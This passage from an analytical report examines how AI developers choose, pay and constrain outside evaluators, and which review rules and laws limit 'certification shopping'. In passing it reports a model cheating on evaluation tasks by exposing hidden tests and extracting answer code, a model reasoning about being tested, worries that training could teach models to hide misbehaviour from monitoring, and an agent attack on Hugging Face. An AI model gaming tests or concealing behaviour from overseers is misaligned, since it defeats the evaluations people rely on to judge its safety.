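The models fit today's AI evaluators poorly, mainly because developers can generally release their most advanced systems without an outside body's approval. Evaluators report what they find, and the developer decides what to do about it, so it doesn't need to search for an evaluator that will approve its system. But the developer chooses its evaluators and controls what they can examine, so some of the pressures behind certification shopping already exist.

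### Who examines the most advanced systems?

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and three private organisations do much of this work. METR, an American non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Apollo Research tests whether a model would secretly work against its developer. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

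A developer may use all five evaluators for one system. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

Private evaluators can take money from the developers they examine, though some refuse it. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, as payment or free use of its models, and never makes it depend on the results. This removes the contingent fee that tempts auditors to lie in Bolton and colleagues' model, but an evaluator may still want the developer to hire it again.

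METR took no payment when it investigated an attack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out on the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It can afford to refuse payment. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

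For evaluators, access is harder to replace than money. Anyone can test a public product, but only the developer can provide unreleased models, versions without safeguards or a full record of a model's reasoning. Even the two government bodies work with OpenAI under agreements that OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes as voluntary.

These evaluators issue findings rather than certificates. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as "additional evidence" for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses whether Anthropic supplied enough evidence for claims in its own risk report. Such a review can embarrass a developer, but it doesn't permit or forbid a release.

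METR (2026) came closer to giving a verdict in its report on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, concluding that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. But METR also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

### What may evaluators publish?

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators. They require an evaluator to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, and they class the results of testing an unreleased model as confidential information. The contract terms are confidential too. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

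METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on trust. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions after the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. Readers of a reassuring report written under such terms can't be sure that the public would have seen an alarming one.

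Evaluators pressed for better terms in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, and OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

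OpenAI's published terms, METR's report and Reuters' account mention no case in which a developer dropped an evaluator over an unwelcome finding. The closest candidate is METR's own experience. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* notes that METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, then seemed to have no special access to later models. This isn't evidence of shopping, because a company can have many reasons for not inviting an evaluator back, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* makes clear that METR had no formal arrangement to lose. However, contracts that keep their own terms secret would make a real case hard to document.

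### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised the same. By mid-November, Anthropic had come much closer than OpenAI to keeping this promise.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and the internal tools that its own risk evaluators use. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

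Commentators soon made the same complaint about the whole programme. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the research teams in many cases and can choose which employees they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements.

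| Evaluator | Works inside | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | internal tools, and conversations with staff as if with a colleague; no customer data, privileged legal material or details of model architecture | Anthropic can't veto a report but may redact narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may interview | OpenAI may request redactions; Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
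| Transluce | OpenAI | six weeks with selected models and tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

OpenAI's evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

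Even limited access of this kind lets evaluators answer questions they couldn't answer by testing from outside. In June, METR worried that further training might teach models to hide bad behaviour from OpenAI's monitoring, and it thought evaluators couldn't check for this in a traditional evaluation before release. They would need to see how the developer trains and monitors its models.

The drawback is that an embedded evaluator may come to depend on one client. The clearest example is Faculty, Accenture's AI business, which became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.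 Anthropic wrote in a blog post quoted by CNBC that pooled or government money should pay for such work in the long term.

An evaluator can become dependent on a developer even if it takes no money. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working inside another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but it would tie each team to a single developer. Much of what the team learned about that developer's systems would be useless elsewhere, so the team would lose a lot if the developer ended the arrangement. The developer would lose something too, because a replacement would have to start over.

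OpenAI's engagements are currently too short to create long dependence, but their short length makes renewal important. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with better access. The two sides haven't settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating the second engagement while it finishes its first report. It helps that Transluce isn't taking payment and has promised to publish which access requests OpenAI declined, but neither gives it a right to return.

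Anthropic's system creates a similar incentive for newcomers. Evaluators on the lowest of its three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Those on the middle tier can publish without approval, and those on the top tier also get the same level of access as an employee. An evaluator that wants to move up has some reason to avoid offending Anthropic, which decides on promotions, although Anthropic might promote evaluators only for competence.

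### Does a release need anyone's approval?

Hu and Sobel assume that one approval is enough for a release. Today a developer needs no approval, so an evaluator can only change what customers, investors and governments believe about the system. The models of selective publication therefore fit better than Hu and Sobel's, because they describe what readers can infer from the reports that developers let them see.

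The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed in September 2026, comes closest to a one-approval rule. In it, leading AI companies committed to independent outside review. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its embedded evaluators as part of meeting that commitment. A company could apparently satisfy the accord with a single evaluator it chose itself. But the accord doesn't say how a review should work, and it doesn't require a favourable result. The one-approval assumption would fit much better under laws that attach a legal benefit to one verifier's certificate, which the next section discusses.

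Hu and Sobel also let each auditor name the largest release it would accept. Real evaluators usually answer a narrower question agreed with the developer. For instance, METR could say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a particular danger level, but nobody asked it to choose between a limited and a full release. In Hu and Sobel's theory, a developer can sometimes gain by restricting auditors' options in this way. There is no sign that OpenAI framed the question for that reason, since its framework already defined the danger levels.

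Evaluators can propose a broader evaluation than the developer accepts. METR suggested a broad survey of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something less extensive. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope.

Developers do sometimes take advice. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI went through a process closer to peer review than to asking for permission. It asked outside experts to review how it had estimated the worst harm the models could do. It then changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

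### What do evaluators see, and what do they want?

The auditors in Hu and Sobel's model all know the same facts, while OpenAI's four embedded evaluators each examine something different. Apollo examines whether models could covertly work against their developer, and METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type. Transluce reviews the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings during training.

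This division of labour covers more risks than four copies of the same assessment would. A developer can't easily shop for a better answer when it has asked each of the four questions only once, but nobody, including the public, gets a second opinion to check the answer against.

The arrangement resembles the persuasion models, in which the developer decides what evidence the auditor sees. But the auditor in those models knows exactly how the developer chose the evidence, which real evaluators have to find out. When METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The work grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received more complete records only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data, and evaluators could miss less obvious gaps.

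The same investigation provides the best evidence against another assumption, that auditors care only about the final release. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Their motive was partly public-spirited, since the public would learn less if developers stopped inviting evaluators. But a developer can exert pressure this way without paying anyone. Future access could replace the fee in Bolton and colleagues' condition for lying.

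The two organisations said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to edit the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and that OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. These statements don't justify concluding that they softened their findings to please OpenAI. The episode shows that an evaluator can worry about access even without a fee, but not that this worry produces a false pass.

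Access can also affect the people inside a company who talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said all three had violated its rules on sensitive information. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn less if other employees now speak less freely.

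Hu and Sobel's more complicated examples also require auditors to know one another's full rankings. Those examples apply little here, because a rival auditor would find it hard to say whether Apollo, for instance, would prefer a public release with safeguards to a limited release without them.

OpenAI's choice of evaluators is some evidence that it was not simply looking for leniency. It invited METR back even though METR had publicly criticised the company less than three months before signing the November agreement. A developer that wanted only a friendly verdict could probably have found a more lenient evaluator, though perhaps not one whose name would reassure as many people.

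### Return visits and the number of evaluators

Developers go back to the same evaluators, but usually with a new model. METR has reported on OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, among others. In Hu and Sobel's repeated-rounds protocol, the developer keeps returning with a smaller request about the same system. In practice, the systems become more capable each time, and no developer appears to have promised to stop asking once it got a certain answer.

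Argenziano and Gilboa's model of precedents is a closer match. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max low-risk partly because it was a small step beyond GPT-5, which METR had already examined. In theory, a series of small steps could lead far from the AI model the evaluator first accepted. METR guards against this by testing each model again, so it doesn't rely only on its earlier verdict.

There may be too few evaluators for developers to shop around much. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, says that few organisations can conduct rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. The evaluator METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In a narrow field such as autonomous AI research, a developer that stopped working with one respected evaluator might struggle to find another.

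A small market makes shopping harder but doesn't rule it out, because a developer needs only one willing alternative. The market is also growing. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Large consulting firms such as Accenture have entered too. New evaluators will give developers more choice, and those without donors may need clients more than METR does.

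### Would a second evaluator catch what the first one missed?

Evaluators probably share some errors, although nobody seems to have measured how often. GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the tests it was taking. If a model recognises tests and behaves better during them, every evaluator that relies on such tests could reach the same wrong conclusion.

Developers also give all evaluators some of the same material. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide written for outside assessors in general, and METR relied partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. A mistake in either could affect several evaluations at once.

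A newer risk is that evaluators who use similar AI agents may overlook the same evidence, even if the people involved never speak to one another. METR and Redwood had so much material on the Hugging Face attack that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report, quoted by Mother Jones, that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

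Differences in method should make evaluators' errors less alike, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often design their research differently. This would make second opinions more useful, but it would also make shopping more rewarding.

### When the result depends on the method

Two cases from 2026 show how far results can vary even when nobody is dishonest. In the first, METR estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

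The model often cheated. In one task it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depends mainly on how these attempts are counted.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
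|---|---|---|
| counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest. Each treatment has some merit, because a model that cheats has not done the task but may have shown the skills that make it dangerous. METR published all three results and considered none of them a robust measurement.

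The second case concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model plays them through a *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. With the second harness, it scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting.

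OpenAI had criticised the standard harness about five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and removed its oldest messages when the record became too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argued that its products use the changed settings, so a test without them understates what customers get.

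ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The score from the standard harness compares all models under the same conditions, while the other score shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools.

Neither case shows certification shopping. In each, a single organisation produced the results, published them all and explained why they differed, and no release depended on the outcome. OpenAI argued for a method that favoured its model, but did so publicly and gave reasons anyone could check.

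The cases show how much a developer could gain by shopping if approval ever depended on such numbers. Suppose three honest evaluators each used one of METR's three treatments, and the developer needed to publish only one report. It would choose the evaluator that counted cheating as failure, because a model with a short time horizon looks less dangerous. Skreta and Veldkamp describe this situation, in which sellers have more room to choose among honest verdicts as the product gets harder to measure.

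A developer needs a high score to advertise a model but may need a low one to get a safety certificate. The realistic settings OpenAI argues for would make a test of dangerous capabilities stricter, because a harness that limits the model's performance could hide a risk.

Readers may miss important context even when developers publish every result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the 99.9 per cent score in its opening paragraph. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage, and a rule forcing developers to publish every result would not have prevented it.

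### Would levels of assurance help?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, argues that outside assessments of AI lack depth and common standards. Brundage and colleagues found that most assessments rely on public information and products. Readers often can't tell exactly how the evaluator ran a test, whether the result would hold in other conditions, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad news. When developers do grant deeper access, they usually negotiate separate contracts, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

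Testing a model on its own also misses risks that arise from how a company works. For example, a developer may use a model internally without releasing it, or protect it poorly against theft. A report can go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or the software around it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and their conclusions are mostly limited to a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

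- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice at the time of writing. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for the most advanced AI systems in general.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

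METR's later arrangement with Anthropic seems to partly meet AAL-2, since its researchers can use internal tools and talk to staff. Transluce's six weeks with selected material at OpenAI are harder to assign to a level. A published level for each would let readers compare the two arrangements without studying both contracts.

The levels would help with two of the problems above. Auditors with deeper access would depend less on evidence the developer selects, and readers would no longer mistake a brief check for a thorough one. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, which would stop a developer from insisting on the most flattering one. Several contributors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce. These organisations would gain from greater demand for audits, though the proposal would also subject them to closer supervision.

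However, the levels measure how deeply an auditor looks, not how much risk it will accept, so a developer could still choose the more permissive of two auditors working at AAL-2.

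## Which review rules limit shopping, and at what cost?

Requiring approval from a majority of a fixed panel prevents most lucky passes and keeps few safe systems off the market. It is less effective against auditors who want to please the developer. Limiting that problem usually means having someone other than the developer choose or pay the auditors. EU law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to apply to one certification body at a time and declare earlier refusals. The new American rules on AI audits mostly appear to let the developer choose the auditor.

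### One approval, a majority or all three

The fallible auditors from earlier pass 90 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and 80 per cent of systems are safe. A safe release gains 1 point and an unsafe one loses 3. The table shows the results when three of these auditors judge each system independently and follow their own tests.

| Approvals needed | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Points per 1,000 systems |
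|---|---|---|---|
| one | 99.9% | 48.8% | 506 |
| two | 97.2% | 10.4% | 715 |
| all three | 72.9% | 0.8% | 578 |

Requiring approval from a majority of auditors instead of just one removes almost four-fifths of the false passes and blocks fewer than 3 more in every 100 safe systems. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all false passes but blocks 27 in 100 safe systems. Unanimity is the best of the three rules if the harm from an unsafe release is more than about ten times the benefit of a safe one. That is plausible for a system that could cause a catastrophe, but much less so for a hiring tool.

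Unanimity also causes the longest delays. Suppose the three audits take two, three and six months. If all start at once, a safe system that passes every test can go on the market after two months under a one-approval rule, three under a majority rule and six under unanimity. Under unanimity, running the audits one after another takes eleven months, but it saves money on unsafe systems because the first refusal ends the process. An unsafe system then needs 1.24 audits on average, and a safe one needs 2.71.

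The table assumes that auditors follow their tests, but unanimity can give them a reason not to. An auditor that cares about the release should decide as if its answer will affect the outcome, which under unanimity happens only when both colleagues approve. If the system passed both colleagues' tests, it is still 91 per cent likely to be safe even if it fails this auditor's test, so the auditor should approve it. If all three reason like this, the strictest rule leads auditors to disregard failed tests. Under a majority rule, an auditor's answer affects the outcome only when the other two disagree. The system is then 91 per cent likely to be safe if it passes the auditor's test and 22 per cent likely if it fails, so the auditor does best to follow the test.

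When auditors get the same results but apply different standards, the review rule determines whose standard counts. If three auditors accept risks of up to 1, 2 and 5 per cent, the effective limit is 5 per cent when one approval is enough, 2 per cent when a majority must approve and 1 per cent when all three must.

None of this helps if the developer can pick the panel. Suppose a release needs three approvals, but the developer can collect them from any of ten auditors and hide the refusals. An unsafe system then gets three approvals 32 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent when three particular auditors must all approve it.

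### Recording applications and refusals

A register of applications stops developers from hiding failed attempts. The developer or the auditor enters each application before anyone knows the result, so a reader who sees three applications and one certificate knows to ask about the other two. An entry can reveal that a new system is nearly ready, but a regulator could reduce this loss of commercial secrecy by keeping entries confidential until the release. A bigger weakness is that a developer, like a bond issuer, can sound out auditors before it applies. The register would therefore have to include any contact in which the developer shares test results or gives an auditor access to the system.

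Disclosing refusals limits shopping further, because the next auditor learns what the last one decided. As in the earlier example with five auditors, this can greatly reduce false passes, but it can also make a single mistaken refusal final.

An appeal could let through many of the safe systems that the first auditor wrongly refuses. Suppose a developer can appeal a refusal to two more auditors, both of whom must approve the system. The share of safe systems that get through rises from 90 to 98.1 per cent, while the share of unsafe ones rises only from 20 to 23.2 per cent. The score rises from 600 to 646 points. A majority of three does better, but it needs at least two audits for every system, while the appeal rule needs only one for nine in ten safe systems.

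### What EU law says about order

Article 53 of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation lets a manufacturer apply to any notified body qualified for its type of device, but it "may not lodge an application in parallel" with another body for the same assessment. When applying, the manufacturer must declare whether it withdrew an earlier application before a decision and give details of any earlier refusal. Notified bodies must also tell one another about withdrawals, and they enter refused certificates in a public database.

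So a manufacturer may still shop, but only one body at a time and with its history visible. Without the duty to report withdrawals, a manufacturer that expected a refusal could withdraw and start again elsewhere with a clean record. A manufacturer that changes its notified body must sign an agreement with the new one and, where practicable, the old one, covering matters such as the transfer of documents. Under such rules, the American accountants of the 1980s who never asked their predecessors about a dispute would have found it harder to avoid asking.

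For certain implants and devices that deliver medicines, the regulation requires the notified body to send the authorities its assessment, along with any opinion from an outside expert panel. The body must fully justify any disagreement with the panel. A manufacturer can still find a lenient body, but the leniency is easier to notice.

The ban on parallel applications causes delays when the chosen body has a long queue, because the manufacturer can't also apply to a second one. The European Commission (2025) says that very few notified bodies had been designated when the regulation took effect, which created bottlenecks, although 51 have now been designated. It also blames stricter requirements and unprepared manufacturers for the risk of shortages, so the ban was at most part of the problem. In AI, where few organisations can examine the most advanced systems, a similar ban could cause long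 waits.

The EU AI Act contains a shorter version of the rule. A developer that needs a notified body must declare in writing that "the same application has not been lodged with any other notified body", according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. This clearly prevents parallel applications. Read literally, it also prevents a developer from taking an unchanged application to a second body after a refusal. But the annex doesn't define "the same application", and it allows new applications after some refusals, for example once a developer has retrained a system that used unsuitable data. A developer could perhaps make a small change and call it a new application.

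Annex VII also doesn't require the developer to disclose earlier refusals. Instead, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 45* requires notified bodies to tell one another about certificates they refuse, suspend or withdraw. It doesn't require them to publish refusals, and it includes no specific duty to report an application that the developer withdraws before a decision. The AI Act therefore leaves room for a developer to avoid a reported refusal by withdrawing early, a loophole that the device rules close.

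Annex VII does limit two other routes to a favourable certificate. The body that issued a certificate must assess any later change that could affect compliance, so a developer can't take a problematic update to a more lenient body. Developers also have limited control over the evidence, because a notified body that isn't satisfied with a developer's tests must run its own, and it can demand access to the trained model if all other reasonable means have failed.

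### Which AI systems do these rules reach?

Annex VII covers few of the systems that worry AI safety researchers most. It applies mainly to biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or claim to recognise emotions. Developers of these systems can avoid it by following suitable official standards. For the other high-risk uses on the Act's main list, such as hiring and education, the developer checks its own compliance. An ordinary chatbot needs no Annex VII certificate, however capable its model is.

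High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows those laws' procedures. Amendments published on EUR-Lex, which took effect in July 2026, add parts of Annex VII to these procedures, including the written declaration for the review of the developer's quality management. The amendments also postpone the duties that a notified body would check, which now start on 2 December 2027 for the main list, including biometrics, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

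### A higher bar for each attempt

A ban on repeat applications stops a developer from applying again and again until it passes by luck. It also blocks a developer that was unlucky the first time or has since repaired its system. A rule could instead allow further attempts but make each one harder to pass.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, works out how this could be done for AI systems that leave the market and later apply to return. Suppose the limit is 5 failures per 1,000 uses, and the auditor's test has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a system that is just over the limit. If the auditor repeats the same test at every attempt, a bad system has up to a 40 per cent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. If the permitted error halves each time, starting at 2.5 per cent, the total chance never exceeds 5 per cent, however often the developer tries.

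This protection also makes it harder for good systems to pass. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and the auditor examines 1,000 cases. The system passes the ordinary test about 74 per cent of the time. Under the halving rule, it must complete either its first or second attempt without a failure, and it has a 37 per cent chance of doing so each time. It cannot pass on a third attempt, because even a perfect result from 1,000 cases can't meet the required level of proof. The auditor could examine more cases, but that costs more.

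A less strict scheme gives the developer more room for error after each success. It controls roughly the share of certificates that are false, rather than the chance that any certificate is false. Under either scheme, a developer could try to start over by splitting one product into several, so the regulator has to keep a single account for the whole company.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

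Random assignment, one of the four changes in the Gujarat experiment, stops developers from searching for a low standard and auditors from winning clients by being lenient. This works only if the developer cannot reject its assigned auditor. If one of three auditors is lenient and the developer can withdraw and get a new random assignment, it will need three assignments on average to get the lenient one.

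Random assignment also wastes expertise. An auditor that is good at finding cyber risks may know little about biology. In a specialised field, there may be only two or three candidates. Each new auditor also has to learn how the company works, and the company has to trust it with secrets.

The EU has adopted a limited form of assignment. The July amendments make the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing some high-risk systems that would otherwise need a notified body of the developer's choice. The rule covers two groups, systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission, rather than the developer, chooses a notified body to do the work on the Commission's behalf. It need not choose at random, and it can withdraw the task immediately if the body does it badly. Since regulated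 products fall outside the first group and most other high-risk uses don't need a notified body, the rule will mostly matter for biometric systems.

The developer still pays the notified body under this arrangement. A common fund like Gujarat's would also end that direct payment, but it would need a levy on developers or public money, and someone would have to set the audit fee. It would also need backchecks, because otherwise a careless auditor earns the same fee as a careful one. The fund would not address an evaluator's fear of losing access.

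Public evaluators remove the developer's choice of auditor and the fee it would pay. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and finance. They say that auditors chosen by the client tend to be lenient so that the client will choose them again. Auditors appointed by a public body have a reason to do good work instead, because that body decides whether to reappoint them. They also found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in fields with severe or uncertain risks and sensitive information.

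Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could still review a company's governance and security, or test a model only through its answers, under public supervision. This would limit shopping where it could do the most damage. But they roughly estimate that large jurisdictions such as the EU and the US might need hundreds of staff, and public bodies are slower to add or move staff than a private market. They also didn't measure which auditing systems worked best. A single public evaluator also makes mistakes, and if it wrongly refuses a safe system, the developer can't apply to another evaluator.

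### Making shopping expensive

An application fee discourages developers from trying another audit when they are unlikely to pass. Suppose a certificate is worth $50 million to a developer. If the developer knows its system is unsafe and has a 20 per cent chance of passing each audit, it will keep trying as long as the fee is below $10 million. If its system is safe and has a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would pay up to $45 million. A fee of just over $10 million therefore deters only the developer with the unsafe system. But it also keeps out safe systems whose certificates are worth less than about $11 million, so a fee that deters the largest AI companies could easily exclude small ones.

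A high fee can also make auditors less careful, as Barbos explains in *Project Screening with Tiered Evaluation* (2012). Applicants in his model have some private information about their project's quality, and a higher fee discourages those with doubtful projects. The evaluator knows this, so it trusts the remaining applicants more and may lower its standard.

This might go wrong with the fallible auditors, who approve a system if it is at least 75 per cent likely to be safe.

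| | Moderate fee | High fee |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants that are safe | 95% | 97% |
| Chance that a system is safe after failing its test | 70% | 80% |
| Auditor's decision after a failed test | refuses | approves |
| Share of approved systems that are safe | 98.8% | 97% |

Raising the fee improves the pool of applicants but makes the certificate less reliable, because the auditor no longer acts on its test. Barbos also considers two levels of application, which could stand for limited and full release. If the fee for the higher level is too low, that level may attract the weaker projects. The auditor then sets such a high standard there that applicants with strong projects prefer the lower level. Barbos assumes that nobody can resubmit a rejected project, so his model covers how fees screen applicants but not how they affect shopping.

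AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers choose. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay for accidents out of its own capital, so it has a strong reason not to judge the developer too favourably.

Developers could still shop for insurance. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, its true probability is 3 per cent a year, and five insurers make honest estimates with errors of 1 percentage point. The fair premium is $30 million, but the lowest of the five estimates implies a premium of about $18 million on average. An insurer that wins business this way loses money, so experienced insurers will add a margin to their estimates. New insurers may have to lose money before they learn to do this, and there have been few AI accidents to learn from.

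An insurer also has no financial reason to consider losses above the policy's limit. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident could cost $50 billion, the insurer can ignore the other $49 billion. A legal requirement for more cover would help, but only up to the amount that insurers can pay. Insurance gives the least protection against accidents that cost more than that, which are the ones that most concern regulators.

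### Who chooses the auditor under American law?

California has begun to regulate AI auditors but doesn't require AI companies to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told reporters that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Outside audits solve only part of that problem if companies can choose their auditors.

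AB 1405 deals mainly with conflicts of interest. From 2029, an auditor must register with the state before checking an AI system's compliance with state law, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The auditor may not have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who held major responsibility for the matter at the audited company in the previous twelve months. It must keep its reports for ten years. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but an auditor may still favor a company in the hope of being hired again.

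SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors. An AI Frontiers essay published before Newsom signed the bill described it as having failed, and the signed law protects companies less than the legal shield in that essay. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state must also let companies reuse audits they prepared for substantially similar requirements. This avoids duplicate work, but a company could exploit it by getting the earlier audit under the most lenient similar scheme. Mondaq's summary mentions no rule about who selects the auditor and no duty to disclose a refusal. Since the audits are voluntary, the company presumably chooses the auditor.

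Nine days later, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some deadlines forward. In it, he asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on placing approved auditors inside the leading AI companies and having them verify the companies' safety claims, so stricter rules may follow.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), according to Fox-Sowell (2026) in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. These developers can't respond to strict auditors by skipping the audit. How much they can still shop will depend on who selects the auditor, which Fox-Sowell doesn't specify.

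The table compares these laws with Connecticut's pilot, the proposed FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord.

| Rule | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | What happens to unfavourable results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | no | presumably the developer | no known duty to disclose them |
| Illinois, SB 315 | yes, every year | unclear | unclear |
| Connecticut's pilot | apparently not; a certificate helps in court | typically the developer, from at most five approved verifiers | unclear |
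| FRONTIER Act (bill) | yes, for the largest developers | typically the developer, from licensed verifiers | verifiers report to federal overseers |
| White House Accord | voluntary commitment | apparently the developer | no known duty to disclose them |

The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty could do more against hidden refusals than any known provision of the other four. If verifiers report to federal overseers, a developer can't just hide a bad audit and hire another verifier. The duty's effect would depend heavily on whether it covers audits that a developer ends early. None of the five is known to assign auditors or to forbid a developer from consulting several at once.

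### Should auditors test together or in turn?

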